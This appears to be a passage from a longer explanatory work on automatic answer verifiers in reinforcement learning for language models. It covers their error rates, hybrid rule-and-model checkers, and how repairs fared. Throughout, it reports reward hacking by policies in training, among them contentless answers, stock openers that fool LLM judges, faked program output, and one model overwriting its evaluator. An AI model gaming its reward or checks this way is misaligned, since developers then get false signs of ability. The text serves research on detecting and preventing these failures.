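Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training language models to reason, requires an automatic verifier. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the verifier compares each final answer with a reference answer. A solution receives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In the experiments in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), each training step used 1,024 problems with eight solutions each. That makes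 8,192 answers to grade per step, over hundreds of steps, which is far too many for human markers.

The same programs also produce the scores that developers publish for their models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and reports that changing only the method of extracting the answer can shift a score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

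### Extract, normalise, compare

A rule-based verifier first has to find the answer in a long solution. Developers usually ask the model to put its final answer in a box, with a command from LaTeX (the typesetting language for formulas), and the verifier takes whatever is inside. It then normalises the text, for example by deleting spaces and dollar signs and rewriting all fractions in one style.

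The verifier typically starts with the fastest test, checking whether the two strings are identical, and accepts if they are. Otherwise it tries to read both as numbers and accepts if they are close enough. If that fails too, it can pass both expressions to a computer algebra program such as SymPy, which subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. This test can show that (a+5)(b+2) equals ab+2a+5b+10.

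ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is a simplified version of the checker for the Qwen2.5-Math models. It combines text patterns, a numerical closeness test, SymPy and a library that converts number words into digits. The programmer decides how close two numbers must be to count as equal. The checker in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* allows a relative difference of one part in a billion by default and has a separate, looser setting for percentages.

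Huang and colleagues give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example that defeats such rules. If the verifier deletes units, it compares 3 with 180 and rejects the answer, and it would also accept "3 minutes" as a match for "3 hours". If it keeps the units, it needs a rule for converting hours to minutes. A programmer can add a conversion table, but that won't cover other kinds of equivalent answers. In one of the paper's examples, rules rejected 45° when the reference was π/4, although the two are equal because the question asks for an angle. In another, rules rejected the formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the reference used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n.

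### Recall on real answers

To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four collections and collected 8,000 responses to them from language models. GPT-4o labelled each response by whether it matched the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, some from a fifth collection of general science questions, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

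The researchers then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table shows each verifier's recall.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

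Precision was about 99% or higher in every case, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right. The paper's best-known figure, an average recall of 86%, applies only to VERL's verifier, which mostly matches strings. The other two verifiers, which can interpret LaTeX, reject about half as many correct answers. GPT-4o's mistakes could explain part of a 5% shortfall in recall but could hardly explain a 22% shortfall. Recall was much lower on the general science questions, between 35% and 58%.

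Recall with the same verifier also fell as the model answering the questions improved. Huang and colleagues explain that the rules misjudge answers to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve. Suppose a rule accepts 98% of correct answers that are plain numbers and 70% of those that are complicated expressions. On 1,000 problems, a weak model gets 600 plain answers and 50 complicated ones right, and the rule accepts 623 of the 650, a recall of 96%. A stronger model gets 700 plain answers and 250 complicated ones right, and the rule accepts 861 of the 950, a recall of 91%.

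The rule's rejections are less reliable for the strong model than for the weak one. If the rule accepts no wrong answers, it rejects 377 of the weak model's answers, of which 27 (7%) were right. It rejects 139 of the strong model's answers, of which 89 (64%) were right. A developer who looked through the strong model's rejected answers for mistakes would therefore mostly find correct answers.

### What the 38% figure measures

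In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the share of rejections that are wrong. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer over 250,000 problems four times each and kept 226,000 boxed answers that a rule called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models then judged these answers, and both called 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and disagreed with one. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out correct answers that only one of the two models recognised.

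The data suggest that Prime Verifier rejected much less than 38% of correct answers. If it accepted all of the roughly 775,000 other responses, it rejected about 10% of the correct ones. The rate would be higher if many responses had no box, but 10% is close to what Huang and colleagues found with other verifiers. The 38% figure is easy to misquote. The abstract of *TinyV* itself says that over 38% of the model's responses suffer from false negatives, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites 38% as a false-negative rate, which would mean that the rule rejects more than a third of correct answers.

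The most common cause of error was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into 31 subcategories, which gives an idea of how many exceptions a programmer would have to write.

Some rejections are also debatable. Cai and colleagues give the example of a verifier that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. The two are equal, but a teacher who had asked for lowest terms would also reject 12/36. The reference is also only a proxy for the right answer, and it can be wrong. The re-check for *TinyV* found three problems with wrong references, and even a verifier that compares answers perfectly will reject a correct answer to such a problem.

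### Full stops and line breaks

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested verifiers without needing anyone to label answers. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or switching to a larger style of fraction, so any rejection is a false negative. She ran four configurations of common verifiers and scored each only on the forms it is meant to handle. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

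Two of the four checkers were settings of the same library, Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. They gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Both rejected the answer "one half" when a full stop followed it. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX setting's failures, which earlier accounts had blamed on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Most of these should be easy to fix, unlike failures involving degrees and radians.

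A third configuration, which compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then with SymPy, never rejected a rewrite that it could parse. But it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites. A training program that scores a crash as zero would penalise those answers as if they had been rejected, though crashes need a different fix from wrong rejections.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a verifier errs in practice, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. Math-Verify accepted 93% of the correct answers that Huang and colleagues collected, much more than it did under either setting here. Xin also made up 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare formats. Without them, the range is 57.5% to 88.3%. The audit is better evidence that settings matter, and that two published scores may not be comparable unless both papers report their settings.

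### Whether rules accept wrong answers

With precision near 99%, rules accept few wrong answers, but they can still reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

Xin found an exception. Her three-step checker counts two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. If the reference is 500, it rejects an answer of 501, which is off by one part in 500. If the reference is 10,000, it accepts 10,001, which is off by exactly one part in 10,000. Of 1,287 answers that were off by one, the checker accepted the 206 (16%) whose reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. With HKUST-NLP's default tolerance, the threshold would be around a billion. The other three configurations rejected all the off-by-one answers, so the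 fault is specific to this design and its tolerance.

More false positives appear in *Principia VerifyBench*, a test set from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026). Its problems have equations, sets, matrices and similar objects as answers. Aggarwal and colleagues took 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only OpenAI's model o3 accepted. Two people judged each answer, and the set keeps the 168 on which they agreed. Of these, o3 had judged 158 correctly and Math-Verify the other 10.

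The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the answers and that 88 of those were wrong. So a widely used rule does accept wrong answers when they are complicated enough. The paper doesn't explain why, but the parser may read only part of a long expression and find that this part matches.

The 88 can't be turned into an error rate, because the researchers sampled only disagreements and took equal numbers of each kind. Wrong acceptances could be rare overall and still make up half the sample. The sample also leaves out answers that both verifiers misjudged, much as the comparison of speech systems missed the mistakes that Kestrel and GPT-4 shared.

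When rules check short mathematical answers, nearly all their errors are false negatives. But the fixed tests often used to check code, which are also rules, produce mostly false positives, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers its fault. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which kind of error is more common depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model.

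### What a model recovers

A language model can read "45°" and "π/4", convert one into the other and accept the match. Aggarwal and colleagues show several such pairs that SymPy failed to match. In one, the reference answer was a product with the index n, preceded by "The generating function is", while the model's answer used the index m and left out the phrase. A person who knows the notation would ignore both differences.

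Huang and colleagues gave several models only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, to test how many correct answers the models could recover. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered 59% of them on average. Its precision was 79%, compared with 17% for guessing, so about one in five of the answers it accepted was wrong. A smaller model trained specifically for the task, general-verifier, recovered 86% with a precision of 90%.

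Language models accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. On *Principia VerifyBench*, o3 wrongly accepted five answers and wrongly rejected five. In the MATH-500 test, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, doing worse than the rule on both measures. Gupta and Joshi also describe a model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Some judges have approved a response containing only a colon, an error that matters more once a model trains against them.

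As with the toxicity classifiers, precision depends on the mix of cases, which here means the share of answers that are correct. At the MATH-500 error rates, the language model's precision would be 96% if 90% of the answers it checked were correct, but only 38% if 20% were. Precision measured on a strong model's answers therefore doesn't carry over to a weaker model's, and training usually starts with a weaker model.

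### Rule first, model second

Huang and colleagues combined a rule and a language model in a hybrid checker. The rule checks every answer first. The model then checks only the answers that the rule rejected, and can change the verdict to "correct". Home Assistant also tries rules before a model when handling voice commands.

The table compares Math-Verify, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the hybrid of the two, averaged over the four mathematical collections.

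| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Model alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Rule, then model | 98.0% | 95.7% |

On its own, the small model rejects almost a quarter of the correct answers, partly because it overthinks easy cases. In the hybrid this does little harm, because the rule has already accepted most of those. If the rule's recall is r and the model accepts a share m of the correct answers that the rule rejected, the hybrid's recall is

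r + (1 − r) × m.

On the MATH collection, the rules' recall r was 0.951, and the model recovered a share m = 0.51 of the correct answers the rules rejected. This gives a combined recall of 0.976, which matches the measured value. Adding the model can't lower recall below r, and it helps even when the model recovers only half of the rejected answers.

The gain of about three points came with a rise in wrong answers, from 0.5% of those accepted to 2%, and from 1.2% to 4.6% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest collection. A better model, general-verifier, improved both measures when used as the second checker, with recall averaging 98.8% and precision 99.1%. However, such static results turned out to be a poor guide to what happens in training.

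Xu and colleagues built their verifier, TinyV, the same way. It is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answers "True" or "False" when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, and it added an overhead of only 6% to training. They also tried a version that writes out an analysis before its verdict, but found it too slow. The model in Huang and colleagues' hybrid also writes out its reasoning, and it lengthened training by about a quarter.

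As with Home Assistant's patterns, sending the model only the answers that the rule rejects can correct the rule's false negatives but not its false positives, and the model adds false positives of its own. If the rule accepts a share f of wrong answers and the model accepts a share g of the wrong answers it receives, the hybrid accepts f + (1 − f) × g of them, which is never less than f. When Xin's three-step checker accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000, for example, the model never receives that answer, even if it would have rejected it.

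Asking the model to confirm the accepted answers as well would catch some of these errors, but it would require a model call for nearly every answer. It would also bring back the model's false negatives, so recall with the small model in the table could not exceed 76%. A simpler fix for the off-by-one error is to change the rule to require whole numbers to match exactly.

A developer can make that repair only if they know about the error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers cannot, in general, detect wrongly accepted answers from what they can observe during training. Someone has to audit some of the answers by other means, including answers that the rule accepted.

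## Training a model against a model that checks its answers

For checking a fixed set of answers, a verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of them is nearly as good as a perfect one. In reinforcement learning, however, the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers the verifier accepts, so a kind it wrongly accepts can spread until the model writes little else. The online shop's customers had to find by trial and error which phrases brought up a refund form. Training automates this search, trying hundreds or thousands of answers at a time and adjusting the model after each round.

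### Eight answers to one problem

Most of the experiments on this use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy, which is the usual name for the model in training, writes several answers to the same problem. The verifier gives each answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and the program computes the answer's advantage by comparing it with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

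Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes for larger advantages. The advantages in a group of eight are as follows.

| Answers accepted | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
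| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

An accepted answer counts seven times as much when it is the only one accepted in its group of eight as when seven are accepted. If all eight get the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

The formula uses only the verifier's verdicts. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard math problem. Seven are serious but wrong, one is blank, and the verifier accepts only the blank. The blank gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a correct solution would have got, and training makes the seven serious attempts slightly less likely.

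### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems using their hybrid verifier, in which a model rechecks only the answers that a rule rejects. Before training, the model averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the rule alone raised the average to 55.0, while training with the rule and a small, untuned language model as the second checker raised it to 57.3. Longer training did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the rule recognised only 47% of correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points. Each mathematics score comes from the best checkpoint (saved copy) of one run, so a point or two could be due to chance. Still, the results fit the idea that rejecting correct answers wastes part of the training.

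The researchers then fine-tuned the second checker. On answers that the rule had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Training the policy against this checker went normally until about step 450, when the reward jumped. GPT-4o had been independently grading the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and this "oracle reward" fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, and the tuned checker accepted both.

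The best checkpoint of that run scored 55.6, barely above the rule alone, and later checkpoints scored lower. On a second problem set, switching to the tuned checker lowered the score from 58.7 to 55.5.

A third kind of verifier, xVerify, is a language model that outputs only a verdict, without writing out any reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against its 3-billion-parameter version, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, and the scores didn't collapse. They offer two explanations. A verifier that writes out its reasoning can go wrong partway through, because a confident phrase in the answer influences the text leading up to the verdict. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a model to ignore features of an answer unrelated to its correctness.

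Huang and colleagues also tested many checkers directly, with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the answers that merely claimed to be correct, while xVerify accepted about 1% or less of every kind they highlight. But these tests don't explain the training runs very well. The untuned checker accepted 24% of symbol-only answers and 21% of gibberish, and the tuned one accepted 30% and 11%. By those figures the two are about equally weak, yet the policy exploited only the tuned one. The researchers suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the untuned checker's weaknesses.

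### Stock phrases and a large judge

A larger judge doesn't solve the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed against a judge with 72 billion parameters. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock openers, phrases that announce a solution without giving one. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs were the same opener. The judge always had the reference answer in its prompt, so it only had to detect that the policy's text contained no answer to compare.

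Zhao and colleagues then gave many judges ten answers with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opener, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers and how well they agreed with people on ordinary ones.

| Judge | Contentless answers accepted | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 0.81 |
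| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| The same, tuned on 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| The same, with 20,000 counterexamples added | 0.1% | 0.90 |

The 72-billion-parameter judge agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does, but it accepts answers with no content more than four times as often. Ordinary test sets contain almost no such answers, so testing on them can't reveal this difference.

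The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' fix. They had a language model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restates the task, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They fine-tuned a judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary verdicts. None of the ten test phrases occurred in the fragments, so the judge didn't just memorise the phrases.

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary verdicts, which had already cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The counterexamples mattered more for the worst case, the single phrase and question set with the highest acceptance, where they lowered the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case matters more than the average because a policy in training needs only one phrase that works. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has trained a policy against the repaired judge, so how well it would resist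 such training is unknown.

Two simpler fixes had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the larger Qwen judge's average acceptance of contentless answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the larger judge's prompt cut its acceptance of these answers from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general questions. Leaving it out would also bring back some false negatives, because whether 45° and π/4 match depends on the question.

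### How much random error training tolerates

Other studies make verifier errors look almost harmless, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose that an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f, its false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability n, its false-negative rate. A correct answer then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is the strength of the training signal:

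J = 1 − f − n.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the mean is

(1 − p)(1 − n) + pf = (1 − n) − pJ.

After the subtraction, a correct answer has an average of pJ and a wrong one −(1 − p)J. A perfect verifier would give p and −(1 − p), so the errors have simply multiplied both by J. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size again but not the sign.)

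J is about 0.90 for the rule and about 0.50 for the language model, based on the error rates Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow this through a whole training run. In their idealised model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative wrong answers take over. Random errors therefore change how long learning takes but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". When they trained a policy to write Python programs with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

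Real training runs are limited in length, though, so slower learning can produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the policy in these experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Even so, some policies tolerate surprisingly many wrong rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared to 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another experiment, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

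The formula also fails in the other direction. Purely random rewards have a J of zero, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with them, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. One suggested reason is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model, and most of the gain vanished on a newer test. This explanation is still disputed. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 use a Qwen model, so some of the reported tolerance may be specific to Qwen models.

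### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The calculation assumed that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. This is false for a judge that accepts blank answers, because its errors also depend on what the answer looks like, which the policy controls. As blanks become more common, the false-positive rate rises. A J measured before training then no longer applies, because the mix of answers has changed.

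In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this by adding known faults to a perfect checker. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with the unaltered checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

Random errors mainly slowed learning, as the earlier work had found. Predictable false negatives also mainly slowed it. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, a Qwen model was delayed at first but then learned to answer in Chinese. Another model, OLMo, padded its answers with repeated English words, which happened to cause errors in the program that detected the language.

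Predictable false positives did more damage. Egashira and colleagues made one checker accept any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accept any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% when the checker had no fault. With "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and then did the arithmetic as usual. Since every answer passed, training did little to improve its arithmetic, but didn't make it much worse either. With "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the output without running it, so training reinforced a habit that nearly always gave the wrong number.

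They measure this difference as a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common before training, but disappeared before they could do harm if they were rare. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even if they had been rare, because they spread along with the correct answers.

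Another comparison shows why the error rate is a poor guide. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value, and the policy's accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the range by accepting errors on only one side, for example those that were too high. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy trained against it ended up worse, especially OLMo. According to the researchers, errors in both directions roughly cancel, while errors in one direction teach the policy to overestimate.

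### Predicting the first exploit

These faults were artificial, whereas real judges have many weaknesses at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which weaknesses a policy will exploit first. A policy can learn a pattern that fools the judge only if it sometimes writes that pattern by chance and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiplied how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product the pattern's exposure.

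For example, the tuned checker from Huang and colleagues' experiment accepts one symbol-only answer on 63% of problems. If the policy writes 256 answers at each training step and 2% of them are this one, the checker rewards about 3.2 of them a step (256 × 0.02 × 0.63). The untuned checker accepts the same answer on only 13% of problems, so it would reward about 0.7. In the main experiments, the policy never exploited a pattern that started below 1.92 rewarded answers a step.

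This probably explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle better than a weak policy does. Their tests averaged over many answers of each kind, and the two checkers had similar averages. But the acceptance rate for the particular answer a policy writes can differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in 36 main runs with seven judges. Without intervention, only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns of worthless answer they studied, far too few for training to reinforce. They therefore replaced between 0.3% and 4% of the model's fine-tuning examples with examples of each pattern, varying each pattern's share across three starting models. Before each run, they recorded every pattern's exposure.

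The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's acceptance rate for a pattern multiplied by how often the policy wrote that pattern at the start. That first pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in 6 runs and the highest starting frequency in 2, but in 5 runs it had neither. In 6 further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns each, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all 6, and exposure also predicted roughly when the exploitation would begin.

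They also measured how well each score separates patterns that the policy exploited from those it didn't. The measure (AUROC) is the chance that a random exploited pattern scores higher than a random unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. Exposure had an AUROC of 0.974 on the four main judges, and the acceptance rate alone had 0.937, so a developer who knows only the acceptance rates can tell fairly well which patterns are dangerous. Static accuracy had 0.379, which is worse than guessing. For instance, the tuned checker was more accurate than the untuned one (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited the tuned checker from all three starting models and the untuned checker from only one.

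Static accuracy still matters, because a judge can be too inaccurate to train with. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, and those with 92% or more improved it.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to these problems, so an accepted trick got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted about two-thirds of answers to easy problems, where the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. A trick that passes 63% of the time does much better than the average answer on hard problems but no better on easy ones, so the policy gains nothing from using it there. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole reason.

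Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs a second exploit followed, and the judge accepted it more often than the first each time. Once nearly every answer in a group uses the same exploit, the policy can improve its score only by finding one that the judge accepts more often.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice, though the share was 3% to 4% in the six two-pattern runs. The policy was small, training lasted 300 steps, and every problem had a whole-number answer. A larger policy might find tricks outside the 14 kinds, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a pattern that isn't on the list.

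### Rules and unit tests as rewards

Policies exploit fixed rules too, so training only against such rules does not avoid the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which a model should find a general rule, but a deterministic checker tests only the labels it predicts. Policies learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. One model eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

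On the other hand, a rule can accept many wrong answers without the model being trained exploiting it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write short programs, rewarding them for passing a set of unit tests (fixed checks that run the program on sample inputs). One group trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a much stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang had chosen the main comparison in advance.

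Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the group trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the true difference is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward under the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Only 48% were wrong. In most of the others, the stricter tests were at fault, for example because they used an input that the task didn't allow.

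The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over the 400 training steps, and the untrained models had already made most of the same mistakes. A likely reason is that each gap in the tests let through only certain wrong programs for one task. By contrast, a blank answer can pass on hundreds of problems, so rewarding it on one makes the model more likely to give it on others. Zhang limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, and a stronger model might find a trick that works across tasks.

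*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately odd inputs, to look for such weaknesses before training. Ray wrote faulty verifiers for mathematics, code and structured commands, and they accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers. Those rates reflect faults he put in on purpose, so his test of Math-Verify is more informative. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a clearly marked final answer, so a lenient grader might accept them too.

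Ray also ran simple search programs against the faulty verifiers. With the mathematics checker, one program reached a reward of 97% while only 15% of its answers were correct. But the program chose from a prepared list of answers, and Ray trained no language model. The experiment shows that searching for reward will find a fault when one of the available answers exploits it, but not that a trained language model would write such answers.

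### What each repair was tested on

Developers can choose from many repairs, but most tests of them cover only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

| Repair | Kind of error in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward for estimated error rates (Cai and colleagues) | Correct answers rejected for their format | Score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 |
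| Let a model recheck what the rule rejects (Huang and colleagues) | Natural false negatives | 2.3 points higher |
| Use a model that outputs only a verdict (Huang and colleagues) | Exploitable false positives, in training | No exploitation in one run |
| Add counterexamples to the judge's training (Zhao and colleagues) | Contentless answers, on fixed sets only | 0.1% accepted instead of 1.1% |
| Block a known pattern with a rule (Lyu and colleagues) | Exploitable false positives, in training | Another pattern takes over |
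| Use a trusted checker at every tenth step (Egashira and colleagues) | Artificial triggers, in training | Prevents most of a plateau but not a collapse |
| Replace weak unit tests (Zhang) | Natural false positives that did not spread | Honest scores, little gain in ability |

The first two repairs deal with false negatives, so they can't be expected to stop a policy that has found a trick. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting for error rates also fails when the wrong reference answers resemble the policy's mistakes. Rechecking the rule's rejections can even create the problem, because every blank answer that the rule rejects then goes to the checking model.

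Blocking known patterns resembles adding exceptions to a keyword list. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated a run, the next exploit started only 10 or 20 steps later than the original one. Blocking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did not change which pattern dominated, because the policy rarely wrote it.

The trusted checker works better against a plateau than against a collapse. With the "python" fault, Egashira and colleagues had to use the checker at every second step to save the run. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the trigger and learned to put correct arithmetic next to it. A developer who can run a trusted checker that often may prefer to use it at every step.

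One study, described by Gupta and Joshi, has tested training a judge on counterexamples. Researchers searched for short strings that the judge wrongly accepted, fine-tuned it to reject them, and then trained policies against it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so a more persistent policy could probably still exploit it.

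The verdict-only verifier has the best record. It rejected nearly all worthless answers in fixed tests, and neither Huang and colleagues' policy nor any of Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited a version of it. However, it recovered only 78% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, compared with 86% for general-verifier, which reasons in writing. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward raised scores by only 0.8 points. For short mathematical answers, a developer whose rule already has high recall would gain little by adding any model.

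Researchers have to monitor a training run with a different verifier from the one that supplies the reward, because using the same judge for both would repeat the metric interference that distorted the translation rankings. GPT-4o exposed the exploitation in Huang and colleagues' runs, but it also accepts some contentless answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the policy's outputs fooled the independent judge too. Simple rules can help with monitoring. Lyu and colleagues flagged responses that contained neither a filled-in answer box nor any real mathematical work, and their rules agreed with human labels on all 150 responses in a sample. Such rules run quickly and will detect a policy that has stopped doing mathematics, but not one that writes pages of plausible working and reaches a wrong answer.
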